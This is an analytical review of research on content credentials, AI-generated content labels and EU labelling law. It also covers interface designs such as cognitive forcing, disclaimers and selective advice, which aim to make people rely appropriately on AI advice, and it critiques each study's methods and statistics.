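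Two of the posts paired composite images with false claims. About half the participants saw only normal credentials. The rest saw some credentials with the warning "incomplete", meaning an edit had gone unrecorded, or "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with the record. The researchers didn't explain these terms in advance.

| Posts | Change in trust | Change in belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
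| Composite about everyday life, false claim | −0.75 | −0.92 |
| Composite about national topics, false claim | −0.65 | −0.82 |
| True claims, feed with only normal credentials | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| True claim, "incomplete" credential | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| True claim, "invalid" credential | −1.14 | −1.24 |

In the feeds without warnings, the credentials helped viewers tell true claims from false ones. Belief in false claims fell by 0.35 points on average, while belief in true ones hardly changed. Few of the artifacts in earlier sections did as well. No group rated the posts twice without credentials, so some of the change may have come from viewers simply reconsidering their ratings, but they would have had to do so mainly for the false claims.

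But the result depends heavily on the two composites. Both were deceptive, so a viewer who distrusted every composite would have looked discerning. A news photograph with the agency's logo in one corner is also a composite, and Feng and colleagues worry that viewers would distrust harmless composites too.

The warnings reduced trust most in honest posts. Feng and colleagues compared people who saw the same genuine news article with and without an "incomplete" warning, and trust fell by 0.48 points more among those who saw the warning. For an "invalid" warning on another genuine article, trust fell by 1.13 points more. Some doubt is reasonable when a record shows signs of tampering, but an incomplete record is much weaker evidence because it may only mean that a newspaper's picture desk uses old software. Each comparison used a single article, so the size of the effect may differ for other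 stories.

Participants' comments suggest that they mistook an assessment of the provenance record for an assessment of the image. One proposed replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source". Another liked that the icon's colour showed "there could be a problem with the image", when it showed a problem with the record. Several wanted traffic-light colours to indicate what to trust, which would add to the confusion. Yet participants rated their understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5 on average, another case of people overestimating their understanding.

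This confusion could also help people discredit a real photograph. They might only need to damage its credential and repost the picture with the resulting warning.

### A genuine photograph with a false caption

One post in the study paired a real photograph with the claim that a meteor had fallen into a volcano. The camera's angle made it look that way. Calculations later showed that the meteor probably came down about 10 kilometres away, and the photographer heard no crash.

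If the camera had signed this picture, the signature would be valid and the hash would match. The recorded time and place would seem to support the caption, since the photographer was pointing a camera at that volcano as the meteor passed. But nothing in the record could show where the meteor landed. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a valid manifest can support a file's chain of custody without establishing that the event in the picture happened.

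A credential can expose some false captions. If someone reposts a photograph of a 2019 flood and says it was taken last week, the date in the credential's record contradicts the caption. But the viewer has to open the record and compare the date with the caption, because the icon alone looks the same whether the caption is true or false.

A clean record may even make a false caption more convincing. In Feng and colleagues' study, credentials on unaltered posts about everyday life, a category that probably includes the meteor picture, raised belief in the accompanying claims by 0.21 points but brought people's ratings no closer to the truth on average. This would happen if credentials raised belief in true and false claims about equally. This is an inference from group averages, not a result for the meteor picture itself, so it would be well worth testing in an experiment on false captions.

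### Credentials on news sites

The largest experiment on credentials, reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026), found that they increase trust in news outlets. The 6,114 participants, in Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, each saw six article previews, three from an outlet with high public trust, such as BBC News, and three from one with low trust, such as The Sun. The previews had no credential, only a logo, a summary of the image's source, or a full panel with the image's history. These four conditions don't correspond to the four levels in C2PA's guidance, and participants saw the details without having to click.

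The table shows the changes compared with no credential, all on seven-point scales.

| Display | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source summary | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

Outlets with low trust gained slightly more, by about 0.05 points for each step up in detail. Trattner and colleagues suggest these outlets had more room to improve. The logo alone, which is closest to what most people would see on a real site, did not benefit the American outlets.

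Trattner and colleagues argue that a verifiable history justifies this trust because readers can inspect where an image came from instead of taking the outlet's word for it, and an outlet that opens its records becomes more accountable. They also cite research showing that people are worse at recognising true news than at spotting false news. If readers are too suspicious of honest reporting, more trust would correct that.

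This is a reasonable case for credentials in general, but the experiment can't show that the added trust was deserved. The researchers used only stock and editorial images and deliberately left out AI-generated ones. Without deceptive images, the study couldn't test whether credentials helped people tell genuine pictures from deceptive ones.

The researchers couldn't verify how the pictures had been edited, so they filled those sections of the histories with the same placeholder text, and they invented some other missing details. Trust still rose, so participants were responding to the appearance of a verifiable history. A dishonest outlet could imitate that appearance by printing a similar panel without a signature behind it. The full panel also described how the outlet had verified the image, which a signature can't confirm. That assurance may explain part of the last step.

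The clarity ratings are weak evidence of understanding. Participants rated whether it was clear who had created the image and when, shortly after some of them had read the creator's name and the date, so a large increase was almost guaranteed. No question tested whether they knew what the credential doesn't establish. Asking whether the panel shows that the article is accurate would have been more informative.

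The main question was whether people generally trusted information from the outlet. But a genuine stock photograph of a trading floor is not evidence that the inflation figures in the accompanying story are right. If The Sun and BBC News both add credentials to stock photographs and both gain trust, readers are no better able to tell which one to believe. The small extra gain for low-trust outlets is an improvement only if the public had trusted them too little.

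These results are compatible with Feng and colleagues' finding that credentials often lowered trust. The credentials in that study revealed composites and broken records, while those in Trattner and colleagues' study showed nothing suspicious. In both studies, people seem to have judged the content by the state of its record. That works when deception leaves traces in the file, which a false caption does not do.

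### Whether credentials reach people on platforms and phones

Both experiments drew participants' attention to the credentials. Feng and colleagues introduced the icon beforehand and scrolled the feed to each post, and a couple of participants said they would otherwise have missed the icon. Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that their prominent display, which was larger than the labels news organisations have preferred, probably increased the effect.

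On real platforms, viewers often have no credential to notice. In 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video that carried a credential to eight social platforms, and all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and it did so in the description, where viewers had to look for it.

Platforms can also use a file's credential or similar data to add an AI label. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms in 2025, and only 169 were correctly labelled. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) describes a smaller audit in which LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 percent of posts, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube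 correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Labelling can therefore work when both the generator's maker and the platform support it.

These audits measure what platforms display, not what people see or open. There seem to be no published figures on how many users open a credential on a live platform or a phone, although platforms could easily count the clicks. More devices can now sign photographs, including Google's Pixel 10 and recent cameras from Nikon, Canon and Leica. But C2PA warned in its deployment guidance in July 2026 that most of the public would not yet know the standard, and advised publishers to explain the icon in plain language beside the picture.

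Better evidence may soon come from California, where the AI Transparency Act is due to require large platforms, from January 2027, to keep provenance data where technically feasible and let users inspect it. Young and colleagues warn that such rules could also lead platforms to display older, unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. They recommend that public tools show only results that software can verify with high confidence, or at least separate them clearly from the rest. Viewers who take a valid signature as proof that a picture is true are unlikely to notice when the signature is missing.

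## Labels that say content is AI-generated, and content without them

An AI label is much simpler than a content credential, but people can still misread it. It identifies a picture as made by AI, but people may also use it to judge whether the claim beside the picture is true or whether someone meant to deceive them. A charity could illustrate an accurate report on flooding with an AI-generated picture of a flooded street. Someone else could put a false caption on a real photograph, deliberately or by mistake. An AI label would be correct on the charity's picture and wrong on the photograph, although only the photograph comes with a false claim.

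The wording of a label affects whether people take it to be about how the content was made or about an intent to mislead. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early study by Epstein and colleagues (2023) that tested several terms. Participants correctly connected "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with the use of AI, but they took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that the content was intentionally misleading. Removing "AI" from "AI Manipulated" therefore makes people more likely to infer an intent to mislead.

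Researchers distinguish process-based labels, which say how content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that said only that a post was AI-generated had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it, and harm-based labels were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. But a platform can add a process-based label automatically if it can read a file's history, whereas someone has to assess a post's claim before the platform can add a harm-based one.

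### True and false claims, with and without AI images

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested the label "AI-Generated" on 1,354 people, about half from the EU and half from the United States. Each person judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image, and there were six posts for each combination. One AI image accompanied a true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. Another accompanied a false claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham.

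The control group saw no labels. The labelled group saw labels on all of the AI images and none of the human-made ones. In the mislabelled group, the labelling was wrong on a third of the posts, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

Half the claims were true for each kind of image, so an image's origin didn't indicate whether the claim was true. Participants still treated the label as a warning. They correctly rejected false claims 84.9 percent of the time when the AI image had a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group, using approximate changes for a typical participant and post, calculated from the odds ratios in the study's statistical model.

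| Post | Change in belief when labels were in use | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | About 3 points lower | Better |
| True claim, AI image | About 5 points lower | Worse |
| False claim, human-made image | About 3 points higher | Worse |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change | None |

These effects are small. If 1,000 people saw a false claim with an AI image, about 179 would believe it without a label and 151 with one. People's ability to tell true claims from false ones (sensitivity, or d') fell from 0.47 in the control group to 0.41 in the groups that saw labels, which is roughly one extra mistake per 100 posts. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the evidence that labels made people worse judges overall is weak. There is stronger evidence that labels changed belief in particular kinds of post, sometimes in the wrong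 direction.

People's general readiness to believe claims did not differ clearly between the groups, probably because labels lowered belief in some posts and raised it in others. A study with only false claims and AI images would have found only the benefit. Wittenberg and colleagues had earlier run such a study and found that labels reduced belief.

The effect of labels in a real feed depends on the mix of posts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used equal numbers of all four kinds of post, but they note that cropped or out-of-context photographs are still a serious problem. If most false claims in a feed came with real photographs, labels could slightly increase belief in false claims overall, because the increase for photographs would outweigh the decrease for AI images.

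Distrusting labelled posts may, however, be more sensible outside the experiment than inside it. If realistic AI images accompany false news more often than true news, a label is a fair reason for some doubt. The researchers couldn't find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. Those sites mostly collect doubtful claims, so the shortage doesn't show how rare true posts with AI images are elsewhere. But participants may have had good reason to wonder why a true news story would need a realistic AI image.

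Most people also seemed unable to tell a perfect labelling system from one that was wrong on every third post. In the group with no labelling errors, 67 percent said they had noticed AI images without a label, compared with 72 percent of the group that saw mislabelled posts, though the question itself may have suggested that answer. About three quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

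### What people infer from a missing label

Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may believe false claims more when they appear with human-made images because of the implied-truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues identified in research on misinformation warnings. When some stories carry a warning, people trust the others more because those seem to have passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect persisted even when researchers explained to participants how the labelling worked.

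Some extra trust in stories without a warning is reasonable. Suppose half of 100 stories are false, and fact-checkers put warnings on 20 of the false ones. Of the 80 stories without a warning, 50 are true, so the chance that each is true has risen from 50 to about 63 percent. People go wrong if they assume the fact-checkers looked at all 100 stories and approved the 80.

A missing AI label is little reason to trust a post's claim, because a platform that looks for AI images isn't checking whether captions are true. It is also weak evidence that the content was made without AI. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), experts examined 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The posts they identified as deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms had put an AI label on only 33 percent of them. The researchers also uploaded content from ten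 popular AI tools, with standard provenance signals attached, and the platforms labelled 61 percent of it.

For example, suppose that 20 of 100 realistic posts are AI-generated and a platform labels a third of those 20. About 93 posts have no label, and about 13 of them are AI-generated. That is 14 percent of unlabelled posts, compared with 20 percent of all posts. Someone who assumed that no unlabelled post was AI-generated would be wrong about that 14 percent.

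The implied-truth effect may explain the result, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest that labels may make people think about the dangers of AI and pay less attention to ordinary misinformation, such as a real photograph with a false caption. Their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could ask participants what they think the platform has checked, then see whether those who think it checks claims are the ones who trust unlabelled posts more.

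One proposed remedy is to label content that people made as well as content that AI made. Mitrevska and colleagues argue for this, and YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on some videos with content credentials. In a submission to the drafters of the EU's labelling code, the research programme AlgoSoc suggested a quality label describing how AI was used and with what safeguards. It argued that this would help prevent people from taking a missing label as a sign that a person made the content. Older and unsupported files would still have no label, and people could easily become too suspicious of them.

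### Labels on text and labels that are wrong

For text, there is better evidence that labels make people more sceptical of labelled items than that they increase trust in unlabelled ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them, seemingly because people assumed AI had written the whole text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe this effect as small and report that, unlike in their own study of images, labels did not change how people judged unlabelled headlines.

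Readers' assumption that "AI-generated" means fully automated matters because the label covers very different ways of working. A journalist might write an article and ask a chatbot to shorten the headline, or a website might publish chatbot text that nobody has read. Readers have good reason to treat these cases differently, but they can't tell them apart from a two-word label. A longer notice, such as "A reporter wrote this article and used AI to shorten the headline", could correct the assumption, but readers might not read it.

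Later results are mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels had "limited broader effects" beyond lowering perceived accuracy. Li and Yang (2024) tested labels on accurate and inaccurate health articles and found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. Labels may matter more for some topics than others, and studies can easily miss effects this small.

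A wrong label can harm an honest creator by casting doubt on their work. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. The new wording is less accusatory but vaguer about what AI did. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people before their experiment, and a few participants were surprised to learn that a platform could mistakenly label a human-made picture as AI-generated. About half the participants worried more about AI images going unlabelled.

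Mitrevska and colleagues looked for signs that people notice wrong labels. They showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces with "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or no label, and recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Brain responses to real and AI-generated faces did not clearly differ. A brain response associated with re-evaluation was stronger for faces with a wrong label than for faces with no label. The researchers conclude that the faces themselves gave viewers little basis for rejecting an inaccurate label.

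That conclusion is doubtful because they kept only the AI-generated faces that a separate group of 169 raters had reliably recognised as AI-generated. Participants in the main experiment may therefore have noticed that the label "Made by a human" was wrong on some of these faces, which would explain the re-evaluation. People would be less likely to notice a wrong label on a convincing fake, which is where they most need an accurate one.

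### Showing supporting evidence instead of origin

A display of the evidence for a text's claims could help readers judge whether it is true more than a label about its origin could. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 81 people in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. Each person read short texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were accurate, and others contained made-up details such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Each person saw one text without any notice, one under an AI banner, and one beside a panel that named sources and counted the verified claims, for example "5 / 5".

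| Display | Average rating of true texts | Average rating of false texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| AI banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 8.08 | 3.93 | +4.15 |

People distinguished true from false texts very well when they had the evidence panel. But the researchers had set the panel by hand to always be right, so anyone who believed it would have done well. The experiment therefore shows that people notice and use a clear signal. Zhang and colleagues call the result an upper bound on what the display can achieve.

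The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the researchers didn't test every display with a true and a false version of every topic. The AI banner was the same on true and false texts, so it couldn't help people tell them apart, yet they rated the true ones 1.66 points higher. The false texts under the banner were all about quantum computing and the true ones were all about silk or matcha, so differences between topics may well explain much of that gap. The evidence panel's 4.15-point gap is large enough that the panel very probably helped, but some of that gap could also come from the topics.

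Zhang and colleagues also built a working version, which scores a text in several steps:

1. A language model splits the text into separate claims.
2. The software searches the web for each claim and keeps up to three results.
3. It gives each result a weight *w*, which is the site's reputation multiplied by the cube of a match score. Reputation is 1 for sites such as government pages and major news agencies, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for the rest. The match score is the share of the claim's capitalised keywords, mostly names, that appear in the search result.
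4. It has the model answer the same question five times and calculates *P*, the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other.

The final score is:

D = (1 − P) × tanh[ (1/5) × Σ (Σ w)^1.2 ]

The inner sum adds up the weights of the results for one claim, and the outer sum adds up the claims. The function tanh keeps the score below 1.

The researchers tested this on 200 answers from a language model, 41 of which another model had classified as containing false information. The score had an AUROC of 0.535, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, with a 95 percent interval of 0.43 to 0.64. The web evidence alone scored 0.47. Checking whether the five answers agreed scored 0.60 without any outside evidence.

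This may be partly because the formula's match score depends on whether a page contains the same names as the claim, not on whether it agrees with the claim. A page stating that Einstein was born in Ulm and later worked in Berlin would count as full support for the claim that he was born in Berlin. Zhang and colleagues also point out that many pages repeat popular misconceptions, so a false claim can appear well supported.

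The score also adds up the evidence instead of averaging it. If the model's five answers agree, two claims with three perfect sources each are enough for a score of 0.90, and scores of 0.7 or more count as high in the paper. Adding ten unsupported claims to the same text would not lower its evidence total. The panel in the experiment showed the number of supported claims out of the total, which is more useful.

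A company could connect this score to the same clear panel, with the same green light and list of respectable sources. Readers would probably trust it about as much as participants trusted the perfect version, because they couldn't see that the signal behind it was little better than chance. A more readable display increases the harm from a bad signal as well as the benefit from a good one.

### Legal duties in the European Union

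The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, mainly concern the origin of content. Providers of generative AI must add machine-readable marks, such as an invisible watermark or signed metadata, to their systems' output. People learn of these marks only if a platform or tool reads them and displays the result. Organisations that use generative AI, known in the Act as deployers, must visibly disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest.

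A 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* notes that this extension, which has now ended, applied only to these marks, so deployers had no extra time for visible labels. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

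The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition does not require a false claim or an intention to deceive. The charity's realistic picture of a flooded street could therefore need a label if it resembled a real place, even if everything in the report were true, while a genuine photograph with a false caption would not need one. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) help organisations interpret these terms. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the guidelines exclude standard edits such as cropping and colour adjustment.

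The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out a voluntary way to meet the duties. Independent experts wrote the code, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. It includes an optional icon of the letters "AI", which organisations can use alone or with the word "generated" or "modified". Signatories must place the icon or an equivalent label where people will see it when they first encounter the content, without having to click. According to the code, the label is meant to inform people about AI's role in the content, not about whether the content is trustworthy.

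The EU tested icon designs on people in several member states. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people recognised the basic icon better when it appeared with a word such as "modified". According to the code's summary, the versions with words were also clearer and easier to notice. These results support using words, but the summary gives no figures and doesn't report whether people took the icon as a sign that a claim was false, or its absence as a sign that a claim was true. The full findings and methods will be published, according to the code.

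In the EU, an organisation doesn't have to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Readers in Altay and Gilardi's study assumed that labelled headlines were written entirely by AI. If an article carries a label only because the law requires it, readers would be right to suspect that it lacked normal editorial control. But a careful newspaper that voluntarily labels an edited article could lose trust because readers suspect the same of it.

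Other exceptions make a missing label less informative. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and Rijsbosch and colleagues think this could cover a large share of social media users. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists labelling as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks such as election interference, but doesn't directly require it. Even if every organisation complied, many realistic AI images could appear without a label. Most of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus group participants thought that all AI images should have one. Anyone who assumes that this is already the rule will mistake some unlabelled AI images for photographs.

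## Interface and workflow designs meant to improve checking

Confidence scores, explanations and labels give people more information. Designers can also change when people see the AI's answer, or what they must do before accepting it, without adding information.

Many designs meant to improve checking reduce overreliance, but a design that made people reject every answer would do that too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

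### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea from medicine to AI advice. They suspected that people seldom study each explanation, and instead form a general opinion of the AI and apply it to all its answers.

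In one study, 199 American online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image.

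| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but didn't improve accuracy across all the meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the averages imply that people accepted its right answers about 72 percent of the time without forcing and 67 percent with it. That gives a d' of roughly 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it, so forcing seems to have made people more cautious and also slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People with forcing still did much worse than people without AI on the meals the AI got wrong.

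The paper reports that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The comparison between groups only partly supports this. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but the differences in trust (3.72 versus 3.91) and in wanting to use the system (3.62 versus 3.78) could be due to chance. The main evidence for the trade-off is correlational, with people who liked and trusted the system more doing worse when it was wrong. This could also happen if trusting people check less regardless of the design.

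Buçinca and colleagues also worry that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share who found both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 percent among these people and from 3 to 6 percent among the rest. But the share who found the right ingredient rose about equally in the two groups, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent. The evidence for a widening gap is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

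### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is probably the easiest forcing design to adopt, because it only takes an extra box on a form. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared it with showing the advice immediately. In the study, 298 people played staff in a university support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of the students.

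Deciding before seeing the AI's prediction increased overreliance, raising the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by a factor of about 1.6, whether or not an explanation was shown. It also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8, or about 10 seconds more per student. The researchers suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to the AI's suggestion.

The results probably differ from those of the meal experiment because people had to catch a different kind of error. In the meal experiment, the simulated AI overlooked an ingredient, such as the one with the most carbohydrate, that anyone could see by studying the photograph. But people couldn't tell for certain from a student's grades and debts whether that student would graduate. The explanations also listed the three facts that best fitted the AI's prediction, so even a wrong prediction came with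 plausible reasons.

The number of possible answers also affects how much overreliance is measured. Participants chose from about ten ingredients, so an independent mistake would usually differ from the AI's answer. When there were only two possible outcomes for a student and the AI was wrong, every wrong answer matched the AI's and counted as overreliance. People's first answers were right only 67 percent of the time, which limited how much extra thought could help.

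Differences between the samples seem less important, since both studies recruited online workers for an imaginary task. However, the meal study offered a $3 bonus to the best performer in each batch, while Spillner and colleagues paid everyone the same, so their participants had less reason to make an effort. Their result also depends on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for everyone, and a different four might have changed it.

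However, people can miss an AI's error even when it is easy to see. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three invented criminal cases in which the testimony pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66 percent got it right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the assessment first.

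The people who judged first then saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change it. Of these, 43 percent ended with the right answer, compared with 34 percent of the other group at the same step, and the difference could be due to chance. Few people in either group endorsed the wrong assessment, and far more chose a "medium" probability of guilt. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, the two groups were again about equally accurate when they confirmed or changed the wrong assessments.

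People therefore made better judgements when they decided first, but they abandoned many of them after seeing the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI for a second opinion and having someone else examine the disagreements. An organisation could save the first person's answer and send the case to a colleague whenever that answer differs from the AI's. The experiments didn't test this, and it would help with an AI error only if the first person had not independently made the same one.

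Other results are also mixed. According to the same paper, Green and Chen (2019) asked people to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested, and found they were most accurate when they made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing made people more biased towards the AI's answer.

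Cognitive forcing can also use questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI drafts for five writing tasks, along with the AI's plan for each. Three of the five contained a planted error. Before assessing a draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some answered no questions.

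According to the abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered it accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the "what if" question, but did not differ clearly from people who answered neither. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of assessing a draft correctly were less than half as high for people asked about assumptions as for people asked no question. The two analyses conflict, so the study gives designers little reason to add either question. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although the people who answered it overrelied the most.

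### Warnings and disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer and two other designs on 400 American online workers. Participants answered two hard logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and then answered again.

One group read the plain advice. The second group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. The third group's advice highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group's advice gave the reasoning but left out the final answer, so readers had to work it out. The table covers logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

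| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

People in all three redesigned conditions followed wrong advice less often. With highlighting or a missing answer, they also seemed to follow correct advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues conclude that only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions.

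Even that result is shaky, because the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and the researchers made twelve such comparisons across the designs, the tasks and different ways of scoring the estimates. One result at that level would not be surprising even if none of the designs worked. The researchers also told participants not to consult outside sources, so they couldn't do what the disclaimer asked, and at most it made them think again.

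The jar task is a clearer example of people accepting less advice without judging it better. When the advice left out the final number, the share of people who moved their estimate at all towards good advice fell from 91 to 67 percent, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85 to 57 percent. Their ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by d', was about 0.3 in both conditions. People who had to work out the number also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who got it directly.

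People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they made the right choice. They also rated all three redesigned versions as less helpful than the plain advice.

A disclaimer that appears under every answer doesn't help people decide which answer to doubt, and they may stop noticing it after a few weeks. Bo and colleagues also raise the problem of people no longer noticing it, and their participants saw the disclaimer only four times. A warning about a particular case can be more informative. Such warnings helped in two studies, where Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a note about unusual apartments and Kim, Liao and colleagues used hedged answers.

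### Feedback and practice

Feedback on past errors could help people decide how much to rely on an AI overall, or which of its answers to doubt. A doctor who learns that she is right less often than the AI may defer to it more in general. If she learns that it often misreads scans of older patients, she can look harder at those scans, and should get better at telling its correct readings from its wrong ones. The experiment by Yin and colleagues gave only feedback on overall accuracy, by telling people their own score and the model's halfway through.

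*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered every question alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six additional aids. They needed help deciding when to follow the suggestion. They abandoned 46 percent of their correct answers when the suggestion was wrong, and corrected only 42 percent of their wrong answers when it was right.

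One of the aids was a chart of the person's and the AI's performance over time. The abstract includes it among the aids that significantly improved accuracy, but the improvement is described as borderline in the results section (p = 0.092). Only 18 people used the chart, and they always saw it on their third look at a question, so they might have improved without it. Feedback would also be hard to provide in many workplaces. For example, a bank that rejects a loan applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid.

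Planted errors avoid this problem because the person who plants them knows the right answer. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes using them as a measure, counting how often people correct deliberately flawed AI suggestions. They might also work as practice, since people who rarely see an error have little reason to keep looking. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such practice makes people better at catching real errors.

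Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 letters drafted by an AI, and 10 contain a real error. Her supervisor adds 40 letters with planted errors, which raises the share of letters with errors from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 21. If the clerk catches 24 of the planted errors, her catch rate is 60 percent. If she also finds 6 real errors, the supervisor can estimate that there were about 10 and that the clerk missed about 4.

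If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, this estimate will overstate how many errors the clerk catches. The clerk may also reject more correct letters because she expects errors, so the supervisor should count these false alarms too. Someone also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

### Showing advice only some of the time

An AI could withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it would be right on 80 of 100 cases, and it withholds 20 answers, 10 of them wrong. If people accept half of the wrong answers they see, they now accept 5 instead of 10, although they are no better at spotting errors. But they have to decide the 20 withheld cases alone, and they may trust the remaining answers more, as in the implied-truth effect.

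*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to an AI adviser that sometimes withholds advice. In a preregistered experiment, participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group always got advice. The other group knew that the AI would advise selectively, and the AI withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions.

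People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when it was given selectively rather than constantly, while other participants tended to accept less. The researchers think this is because confident people tire of comparing advice with their own judgement, whereas less confident people miss the help. The confident group accepted less of the constant advice as the experiment went on, and selective advice reduced this decline.

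All the advice in this experiment was correct, so accepting more of it was always an improvement. The results therefore apply only to underreliance. Selective advice might make a bank's experienced staff more receptive, but the experiment didn't test whether they would also accept more wrong advice.

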